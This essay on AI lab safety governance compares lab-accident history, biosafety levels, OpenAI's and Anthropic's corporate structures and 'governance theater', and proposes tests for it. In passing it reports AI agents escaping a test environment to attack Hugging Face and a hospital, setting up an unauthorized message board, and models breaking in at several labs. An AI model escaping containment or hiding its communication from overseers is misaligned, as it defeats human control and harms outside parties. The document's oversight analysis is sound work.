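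California's workplace safety agency fined UCLA $31,875 over a laboratory accident. Prosecutors later charged Patrick Harran, the professor who ran the laboratory, with felonies, apparently the first felony case over an accident in an American university laboratory. The case ended in 2014 with community service and a payment to a burn center, but no conviction.

In January 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when an explosive compound detonated while he was breaking up lumps in it. His professors had told the students to make no more than 100 milligrams at a time, but two of them had made about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. Nobody had written the limit into a procedure or checked that the students followed it.

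In 2011, the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't issue fines, reported on the explosion at Texas Tech. It found that the research groups had had earlier near misses that nobody recorded or shared. The university's safety program followed a federal standard written mainly for toxic chemicals, so it gave little guidance on explosives. The safety inspectors did not report to anyone with authority over research, and some professors thought inspections infringed on their academic freedom. The Department of Homeland Security, which paid for the work, had set no safety conditions. The board also had information on 120 other accidents at university laboratories since 2001, which was too incomplete to calculate a rate but enough to show that Texas Tech was not unusual.

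The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, tried to explain the pattern in *Safe Science* (2014). Professors raise their own money, choose their own problems and decide when their students graduate, so deans have little power over them and students who object to an unsafe experiment risk their degrees. Universities reward papers and grants, so time spent on a hazard analysis brings a young researcher no visible benefit. Students also leave after a few years and take what they have learned with them. The Academies' committee recommended that universities consider safety when they promote professors and set their pay, and that researchers take the lead on safety instead of leaving it to inspectors. The committee had little accident data, so its explanations rest mostly on its members' experience and what they heard from the people they consulted.

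At both national laboratories and universities, scientists are responsible for the hazards of their own work. A group leader at a national laboratory has a boss who can overrule him, and a federal official can stop them both, whereas a professor usually has no one who acts as her boss. AI labs partly resemble both. Their researchers often work in small teams that choose their own experiments, and a company that values them may hesitate to interfere. But they don't have tenure, and their managers can order them to stop.

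### Biosafety committees and levels

Universities have stricter arrangements for genetic research. Since 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required institutions that receive its money for such research to have a biosafety committee. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution. Scientists must get the committee's approval before starting riskier work, such as altering a dangerous virus, but for many safer experiments they only have to notify the committee when they begin. Since June 2025 institutions have also had to publish the minutes of the committee's meetings.

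Most committee members are the applicants' colleagues, which gives them expertise but makes refusal awkward. Committees also learn only what people tell them. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the laboratory. The university did not report the infection, as the law required, until an activist group obtained its records the following year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which regulates work with the most dangerous organisms, then suspended that research across the university. The university's committee had outside members, but enforcement still depended on the activist group and the regulator.

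Committees rely on a scale of four biosafety levels, which the CDC and the NIH describe in a manual. Anthropic borrowed the idea in September 2023 for the AI Safety Levels in its first Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions | Anthropic's 2023 counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing, ordinary laboratory practice | Models that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk |
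| 2 | Salmonella | Restricted access, protective cabinets for work that may splash or spray | Models that show early signs of dangerous abilities |
| 3 | Tuberculosis | Sealed rooms with air flowing inward | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show some autonomy |
| 4 | Ebola | Full-body suits with their own air supply | Left undefined |

Biologists can place tuberculosis on the biosafety scale because doctors have seen millions of cases and know how it spreads, how often it kills and which drugs work. The next batch of the bacterium will behave much like the last. An AI lab that has just trained a model has no such record, so it has to discover the hazard by testing. The model's abilities may also change when someone gives it better tools or prompts it more cleverly.

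The contrast is not absolute, because biologists also work with new organisms. When the virus that causes COVID-19 appeared, they grew it at biosafety level 3, largely because it resembled the SARS virus of 2003. An AI lab can likewise judge a new model by its predecessor. But resemblance can mislead, even in biology. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that adding a single gene to mousepox produced a virus that killed mice that should have been immune.

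Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 with the caution a biologist would use with an unfamiliar organism, releasing it with level 3 safeguards. The analogy fits the release less well, because laboratories keep dangerous organisms in sealed rooms, while Anthropic sold the model to anyone who signed up and needed safeguards that worked among millions of users. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer relies on moving models up a numbered scale.

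### What AI labs could adopt

The most useful practice AI labs could copy is authorizing each hazardous activity. Under Integrated Safety Management, the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face would have needed a plan, a list of controls and a signature. The safety cases that OpenAI now requires for research jobs with agents are nearly the same thing.

The number of jobs need not make this impossible. Only 18 of the 384 activities at Los Alamos, or about 5%, were in the most hazardous group. An AI lab with the same share and 2,000 research jobs a week would need to review about 94 closely, and many of those would be repeats that one plan could cover. A weapons laboratory's share is only a rough guide, and an AI lab's share will rise as more jobs give powerful agents real tools. A lab should also sort its jobs by hazard before an accident, whereas Los Alamos did so only after it had stopped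 nearly everything, including office work.

AI researchers could also be responsible for the hazards of their own work, as national laboratory scientists are. The person who designs a test of hacking ability knows better than a risk officer where the agents might get out, so she should write the plan. The universities' record shows why she shouldn't be the only one to approve it. A lab could have her manager sign for ordinary tests and, when agents could reach outside systems, also require a signature from someone in a second line as independent as a bank's.

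The right to stop work would also transfer well to AI labs. A researcher can usually pause a training job and resume it from a saved copy, which is easier than interrupting a chemical reaction. But just as a graduate student fears for his degree, an AI researcher might fear that stopping work would threaten his bonus or his place on the team, so managers have to treat mistaken stops as acceptable. Managers should also pay attention when safety staff leave, because safety engineers at Los Alamos quit about two years before the laboratory stopped the work.

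### What AI labs could not copy

The Department of Energy pays for nearly everything its laboratories do, and Berkeley Lab calls it "both landlord and regulator". These roles give the department a kind of control over its contractors that no one has over an AI company.

The government also buys from AI companies, but its purchases are a small part of their sales, so as a buyer it could at most set conditions on those purchases. The Department of Energy is also an imperfect regulator, because it wants the weapons and the research. It paid the Los Alamos contractors bonuses for meeting production deadlines, and it dropped the fine. Its reimbursements do make stopping cheaper for a contractor than for an AI company, whose shareholders bear the cost of a pause. The University of California lost $5.1 million in fees for 2004, while taxpayers covered a shutdown that cost many times more.

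Physical containment is the next obstacle. Plutonium stays where workers put it, and a physicist can calculate how much is safe in one glove box. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so a lab might not notice the theft. AI agents can also leave through a network connection that nobody knew was open. Software limits on access are a reasonable substitute for walls, but a lab has to retest them with each stronger model.

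The laboratories also have no market rivals in their most dangerous work. Los Alamos was the only place in the country that made plutonium cores for warheads, so when it stopped, its customer had to wait. An AI company that closed a main line of research for four years would probably lose its customers and many of its researchers to competitors. Even without competitors, managers at Los Alamos neglected safety in 2011 while they pursued production bonuses, and AI labs have both bonuses and competitors.

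## Nonprofit, capped-profit and public benefit forms

Los Alamos could stop dangerous work for years because taxpayers paid for the delay. At an AI company, investors would pay for it, and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected them to press for speed. Both companies therefore adopted legal forms in which directors must serve a mission as well as, or instead of, shareholders.

Bank shareholders who lose money on bad loans have a reason to replace directors who ignored the chief risk officer. Shareholders of an AI lab have less reason to do so, because most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

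Directors of an ordinary company have little freedom to put such people first when shareholders stand to gain a lot. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors with a public mission could have refused. But a board's neglect of its mission is harder to see than poor profits, which shareholders can check every quarter.

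### A limit on investors' returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, which has no owners and can't sell shares. Training models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money and give employees equity. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI warned investors that this duty came before their profits.

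The company also limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money. A first investor who put in $10 million could get back up to $1 billion. If her share of the profits came to $4 billion, the other $3 billion would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower limits, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that the size of the cap was not transparent.

OpenAI's cap on investor returns would have mattered a great deal only if the company had become one of the most profitable in history. An investor whose stake had grown tenfold still gained as much from an extra dollar of profit as she would have in any other company. She therefore had the same reason to want a risky model released early, and only the board's control could prevent that.

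### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered to hire anyone who left. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

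OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but they could not run the company without its staff and Microsoft's computers. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, therefore questions whether AI companies were right to concentrate on weakening shareholders, when the pressure on OpenAI came from a supplier and from employees it couldn't replace. The article describes OpenAI's experience as possible "amoral drift", a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use for the gradual loss of a company's social purpose under market pressure.

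OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts the firm's finding that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had prompted it. OpenAI published only a summary. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the breakdown in trust and the concern about safety overlap, because part-time directors learn about safety mostly from the chief executive.

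The crisis did not concern a particular model, so it doesn't show whether a mission-driven board would stop a dangerous one. It is better evidence that dismissing a popular chief executive is a poor way to control risk. The power to delay one model for a month is much smaller, but a board's decision to use it is more likely to stand.

### The foundation and its safety committee

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company, which its leaders said was necessary to raise more money. Critics and two state attorneys general objected. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. On October 28, 2025, it removed the cap on profits and converted the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders'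 interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

Public benefit corporation status doesn't by itself require directors to put safety first. Delaware law accepts how they balance profit, the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people it affects, as long as they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision and don't choose something that no sensible person would approve. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue over that balance, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

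OpenAI agreed to stricter terms with the two attorneys general. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) puts Microsoft's stake at 27%. Other shareholders could ordinarily outvote a 26% owner, but the foundation also holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the foundation's written approval before the company changes its mission or sells its main assets.

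On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, so it matters who decides what counts as a safety question. If a model sometimes deletes customers' files, directors must ignore the revenue lost to a delay if they classify this as a safety problem, but must weigh it if they classify it as a quality problem. OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety question.

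The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This is like a bank credit officer's power to refuse a loan, and the White House Accord gives no one such a power. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have acted on the July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but is not a director. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same terms.

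When the agreement came out, experts disagreed about whether it would have any effect. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

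Testimony that Kolter gave in May 2026, quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, provides a little evidence. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. We don't know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted. But he was under oath, and the coalition counted his account as compliance even though it had every reason to find fault with OpenAI.

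Staffing is a bigger worry. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. It also couldn't establish whether the committee knew about the agents' unauthorized message board, which OpenAI staff had noticed in May, two months before the attack. A bank's risk committee would be in the same position if it had no risk department, because it could refuse a loan but would hear about it only from the lending division.

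Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation also has a stake worth close to $200 billion, so a safety decision that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the foundation about $20 billion. The agreement requires directors to disregard that loss, but they will still know how large it is.

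In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021. He serves on the safety committee and is only an observer on the company's board. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports Christiano's statement that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He gives the committee someone who can argue with researchers about their own work, but one more part-time member doesn't replace a staff.

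The California attorney general is the closest thing OpenAI has to a supervisor. Senior company officials must be available to meet the office every quarter. The foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or to losing any of its power over directors. The office can hire experts at the foundation's expense and take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Large banks have examiners on site all year, whereas the office could easily miss a three-day attack if it meets OpenAI only once a quarter.

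### Musk's lawsuit and xAI

Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose. He wanted Altman removed and the 2025 restructuring undone. He also sought as much as $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), though The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* puts the figure at $150 billion. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk announced an appeal.

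The jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, because Musk sued too late. A donor had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, and that period ended while the changes were still under way. A public authority with a continuing right to information, which California has under its agreement with OpenAI, is therefore a more reliable way to protect a mission than a donor who may or may not sue.

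Musk's own AI company, xAI, was less tightly bound to a mission. In an article on AI start-up governance, Fan and Nguyen trace its structure, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, to concerns about AI safety. xAI registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024. A founder who controls a benefit corporation can usually drop the form at will. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which went public in 2026 with power concentrated in Musk's hands.

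### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. According to TIME, he told them it couldn't.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic designed the trust to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share, which gives it power over directors but no claim on profits. This lets a mission-driven body choose most of the board while investors keep their economic rights.

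The founders' power comes from another single share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that this Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and is held by a company called Founder LLC. Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Ordinary shareholders together have the other 49.9%. The founders can therefore decide who fills the three seats that the trust doesn't control.

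If the founders and the trust disagree, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees with special voting shares can together overrule the trust. A similar alliance defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when the staff sided with their chief executive. Anthropic has written this power into its rules, which makes a conflict more orderly.

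| | OpenAI, 2019–2025 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since its listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit's own board | The foundation | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders control the vote on the rest |
| What directors weigh on safety | The mission | Only the mission | The mission, shareholders and people affected |
| Independent body with express power to halt a release | A board committee, from 2024 | The foundation's safety committee | Not clear from the prospectus |
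| Who can sue over the mission | State attorneys general | State attorneys general and some shareholders | Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock |

The trust's independence depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that giving five people this much influence was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped select the first trustees, which may have preserved the mission or made the trustees less likely to challenge the founders. The trust's current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees would probably recognize a chief executive who was hiding things, but would need help to judge whether a model was dangerous.

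The founders' share will eventually expire. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, so anyone trying to take control through elections would need about two years to replace a majority. The trust's power also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Such companies don't need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic's includes its president, Daniela Amodei, a founder and the chief executive's sister. A bank supervisor would probably object to that, though the trust can still reject the committee's candidates for its four seats.

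### Who may stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's scaling policy has no rule for what happens if the Responsible Scaling Officer wants to hold back a new model and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to release it. Under Delaware law the board directs the company's business, so the directors could settle the matter if someone brought it to them. The prospectus doesn't make clear whether anyone must do so. Frazier said he had not seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board.

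The trust has no general vote on releases. It can act only through the directors, except when Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to its rivals. If directors refused to act, the trust would have to replace them, and the new directors could then overrule or dismiss Amodei. Finding and briefing new directors could take weeks, by which time customers would have the model. Dismissing a chief executive has also failed before, at OpenAI.

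OpenAI's rules are better on this point, because the safety committee can override management, but they are also incomplete. Under the agreement with California, the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety. The contract that defines this right isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether each major release waits for the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. A busy part-time committee will stop far fewer releases under the second rule.

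Anthropic could fill the gap by adding a sentence or two to its policy that would keep a model unreleased, if the officer and the chief executive disagree, until independent directors decide. The board already has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither has built AI models, but Narasimhan's company can't sell a drug until a regulator accepts the evidence. The committee could probably also serve as the independent board committee that the Accord calls for.

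### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. OpenAI was still private, although Not For Private Gain cited reports in September that the company planned to list in 2027 or sooner.

A listed American company must publish independently audited accounts every year and unaudited accounts every quarter. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify these reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The act also requires management to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting each year, and at large companies the auditor must give its own opinion of them. A newly listed company has until its second annual report to meet these control requirements, so Anthropic's first reports on its controls should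 appear in early 2028.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules are close to a legally binding version of the Accord's four layers. The company runs the controls, management tests them, an outside auditor tests them again, and independent directors hire the auditor. The act also created a public board to inspect auditors, because Enron's auditor had failed badly. The Accord's signatories could copy much of this, including the requirement that executives personally sign.

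But these controls are the ones that keep the accounts accurate. An auditor must report a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that a serious error in the accounts would go undetected. Containment so poor that a lab's agents escaped a test environment and attacked a hospital would not be a material weakness, though the lab's accountants having no way to learn about the resulting lawsuits might be. An auditor could therefore approve Anthropic's internal controls without examining its models.

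Disclosure duties have a similar limit. A listed company must tell investors about its main risks, and must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This rule covers harm to the company's own systems or data, so it might not apply if the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems. A near miss that caused no losses could reveal a great deal about a model's danger and still be immaterial to investors.

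Listing helps safety in less direct ways. If a company tells investors that its safety tests are thorough when its executives know otherwise, shareholders can sue for fraud, although courts tend to dismiss suits over vague promises. Listing also lets many more people sue over Anthropic's balance of profit and mission. Before the listing, the 2% of shares needed to sue would have cost $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported, whereas the $2 million of shares needed afterward is within reach of a small fund. Most shareholders who sue will probably want more profit, but a fund that cares about safety could sue too.

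Delaware law, which applies to private and listed companies alike, imposes a duty that comes closer to covering dangerous models. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's most important risks. In 2015 contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors because the complaint alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million. A board committee that regularly received reports on dangerous models would probably satisfy this duty, so it sets a low minimum, but it gives directors a personal reason to ask for the reports.

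### Does every form yield to the market?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) on the day Anthropic listed. The report compares Alphabet, an ordinary company that owns Google DeepMind, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Lévesque argues that all three "move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest, because training AI takes so much capital that any company doing it must keep investors happy.

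OpenAI added investors in 2019 because it needed money, and removed the cap on their returns in 2025 because it needed much more. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, in the newsletter Obsolete, argues that the 2025 conditions are weaker than the control the nonprofit had before, at least in theory. It adds that OpenAI had a string of scandals even under that control, so the older form should not be idealized.

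Defenders reply that an ordinary company would be worse, because its directors could be sued for giving up a large profit to protect strangers, while a public benefit corporation's directors have a legal defense. Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors would discount the stock because of the public benefit form, which also suggests that the form has some effect. Frazier called Anthropic's arrangements one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen.

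Companies do not always resolve conflicts in favor of money. Kolter's committee delayed models, and Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks. But legal form may not explain these decisions. Caution can protect a company from lawsuits and regulation, and Anthropic's founders might have been just as careful in an ordinary company. In 2025, SaferAI scored Anthropic's risk governance far above Google DeepMind's. That could be because legal form matters or because careful people prefer unusual legal forms, and three companies are too few to tell which.

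Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software maker Veeva Systems, offer little guidance. All three are far smaller than Anthropic, and none has to decide whether to sell something that might kill thousands of people. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

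VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and that about 20% are earmarked for the public good once earlier pledges by founders and employees are included. These pledges affect who receives the profits but give nobody the power to stop a release, and a fund that holds the company's shares does better when the company sells more.

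OpenAI could easily provide better evidence by publishing the date, length and reason of each delay its safety committee has ordered. A delay to a model that management wanted to sell and rivals were already matching would be a strong counterexample to Lévesque's argument. If both formal delays were only a few days' wait for missing paperwork, Weissman's word "illusory" would seem about right.

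## Telling a working structure from one kept for show

Weissman accused OpenAI of what scholars call symbolic or cosmetic compliance, also known as governance theater, in which structures display control but do not change decisions. A working committee and one kept for show both have a charter, a chair and a calendar of meetings, so outsiders can't tell which is which from an organization chart.

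### Where the idea comes from

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organizations adopt a department or procedure because outsiders expect a respectable organization to have one. It brings legitimacy and resources even if it does nothing for the work. Strictly following every official procedure could interfere with the work, so managers keep the two separate, which sociologists call decoupling. A loan can go unexamined without anyone lying if a bank's lenders assume that the risk committee will catch bad loans and the committee assumes that the lenders will bring it only good ones.

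The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but did not clearly define it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains. In a 1992 study of 346 organizations, the sociologist Lauren Edelman found that they responded by creating equal opportunity offices and written rules, which were visible signs of effort. She and her colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment, so employers had helped determine what the law required of them. The White House Accord's signatories are in a similar position because they will write the minimum standards for their own controls.

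Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check whether a company has a system for controlling its work and seldom look at the work. The company then learns to produce records that auditors can check, and everyone feels reassured. Anthropic's scaling policy provides for a similar review, in which an outside party assesses about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic says the review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes," so the reviewer could confirm that the right people signed a risk assessment without asking whether it was correct.

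Companies can also benefit from appearing compliant, because many areas of American law reduce a company's liability for its employees' violations if it shows that it has an "effective" internal compliance program. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) found little evidence that such programs reduce misconduct and concluded that they may largely be window dressing.

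### Why AI labs are likely candidates

A structure is most likely to be kept for show when the duty behind it is vague, nobody can measure the results, and outsiders are demanding action. A company that must make sure its controls are "operating as intended" can comply by forming a committee, because the company decides what it intended, whereas a reactor operator who must begin a shutdown after 72 hours can't.

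A useless structure can survive when nobody can measure its results. Suppose a working release committee cuts a lab's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 97.5% with a working committee and 95.1% with a useless one. A director who initially thought her committee was 50% likely to work would raise that to only about 51% after five years without a catastrophe.

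Outside pressure makes companies act quickly and alike. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of research since Meyer and Rowan, describes how organizations in the same field come to resemble one another as accepted practices spread. The six companies that signed the Accord promised the same four layers on the same day, and a company that thought an outside auditor was useless would still have had to promise one.

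AI labs meet all three conditions. The Accord's duties are vague, the most serious risks have no record of past losses, and the White House, Congress, investors and the press are pushing for visible action. The labs are therefore likely to have some structures kept for show, but this isn't evidence that any particular committee is one of them.

### Structures that became real

A structure that begins as a show can also turn into a working one. In 2010 the sociologist András Tilcsik published a study of a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal method for allocating money. Officials used the method only for the paperwork and went on deciding informally. To produce the paperwork, the agency hired younger people who knew the method and believed in it. As these hires grew in number and influence, the agency began to make decisions the way its documents claimed.

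That was one agency, but studies of larger groups also suggest that some structures work. In 2006 Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training for managers did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, but making a committee or full-time staff responsible for it did more. In 2010 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied factories that had promised to police their own compliance with clean air law. They were more likely to keep the promise if government inspectors watched them closely, and less likely if they had a poor record. That is discouraging for the Accord, which has no inspectors and whose signatories include four companies that disclosed break-ins by their own models.

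Tilcsik's finding suggests that a lab should pay attention to whom it hires for its new internal team. People who believe in the work may later turn the team into a working one, even if it began for show, as long as the lab doesn't dismiss them first.

### Six tests

A director, supervisor or journalist can apply six tests. Each relies on evidence that a determined company could fake.

| Test | Evidence to ask for | How a company could fake it |
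|---|---|---|
| Has the function stopped or changed a decision? | A dated list of refusals and delays, with what management had wanted | Submit proposals nobody cares about and let the reviewers refuse them |
| Who sets its budget and pay? | The name of the person who decides the head's bonus and could dismiss her | Have her report to the board on paper while the chief executive decides her bonus |
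| What can it see? | Records of the systems and files that reviewers opened | Give full access to a narrow topic |
| Does the company publish bad findings? | Findings that cost it money or contradict its earlier statements | Confess small failures and leave out the large one |
| What happens to people who report problems? | Their jobs and pay a year later | Dismiss them for some other stated reason |
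| Do rules loosen when they bind? | Dated versions of the rules, next to release dates | Write rules so vague that they never need loosening |

The first test is reliable only after many releases. Suppose a working committee would object to one release in ten, and the lab releases a model every four weeks. The chance that the committee objects to none of a year's 13 releases is 0.9<sup>13</sup>, or about 25%, so a year without an objection is weak evidence that the committee is kept for show. The chance of no objection in 30 releases is about 4%, and by then a director should be suspicious. The British change boards that rejected nothing all year had far more opportunities to object. A good committee may also refuse very little because teams stop bringing it weak proposals, so the list should include proposals that teams changed or withdrew after talking to a reviewer.

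### Decisions that reviewers changed

OpenAI has some evidence that its structure works, in the two formal delays that Kolter described under oath and the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's evidence is more ambiguous. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had an internal model apparently more powerful than its best public one and did not plan to release it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) suggests that the model may be specialized for internal tasks, that it may be too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may not want to help its rivals. Withholding the model would be a safety decision only if the reason were danger, and Anthropic was still using it internally. To count the decision as evidence of a working structure, a director would need to know whether a reviewer had objected to a release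 that management wanted.

Anthropic's Risk Reports don't follow the release schedule, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic considers it an advantage that they don't block releases. A reasonable argument for this is that people who know a worrying report will delay a launch have a motive to write a reassuring one. But then some other step must be able to block a launch, and at Anthropic that step depends on the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

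### Who pays the reviewers, and what they see

Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development decisions, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it together with the chief executive, and receives reports of violations. A bank would divide these jobs so that the person applying the credit policy could not also rewrite it. The policy's governance section does not state who appoints the officer, sets their pay or could dismiss them, so an outsider can't apply the second test.

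Shares can weaken a reviewer's independence too. If a reviewer holds $3 million of company stock and her objection causes a delay that lowers the price by 1%, she loses $30,000. A lab could pay its risk staff in cash, or in shares they can't sell for several years, by which time one delay should matter less to the price.

Anthropic does better on access. METR had non-public material when it reviewed the section of the company's February 2026 Risk Report arguing that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticizing the support for the conclusion, not calling the conclusion wrong, but a company managing its image would probably not have let an outsider publish even that.

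Members of Congress had more trouble getting information from Anthropic. In a follow-up letter about the three break-ins by its models, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they called the company's unwillingness to provide requested information "deeply concerning". They also noted that the earliest break-in went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which it found while preparing records for METR. An outside request therefore led the company to search more thoroughly than it had on its own.

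### The Accord's undefined auditor

The Accord requires an independent external auditor or evaluator without defining "independent". Desai warns of a case in which a developer hires a firm to assess its safety controls, and the firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favorable report. If the firm helped design those controls, it is assessing its own work, and if the main risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review.

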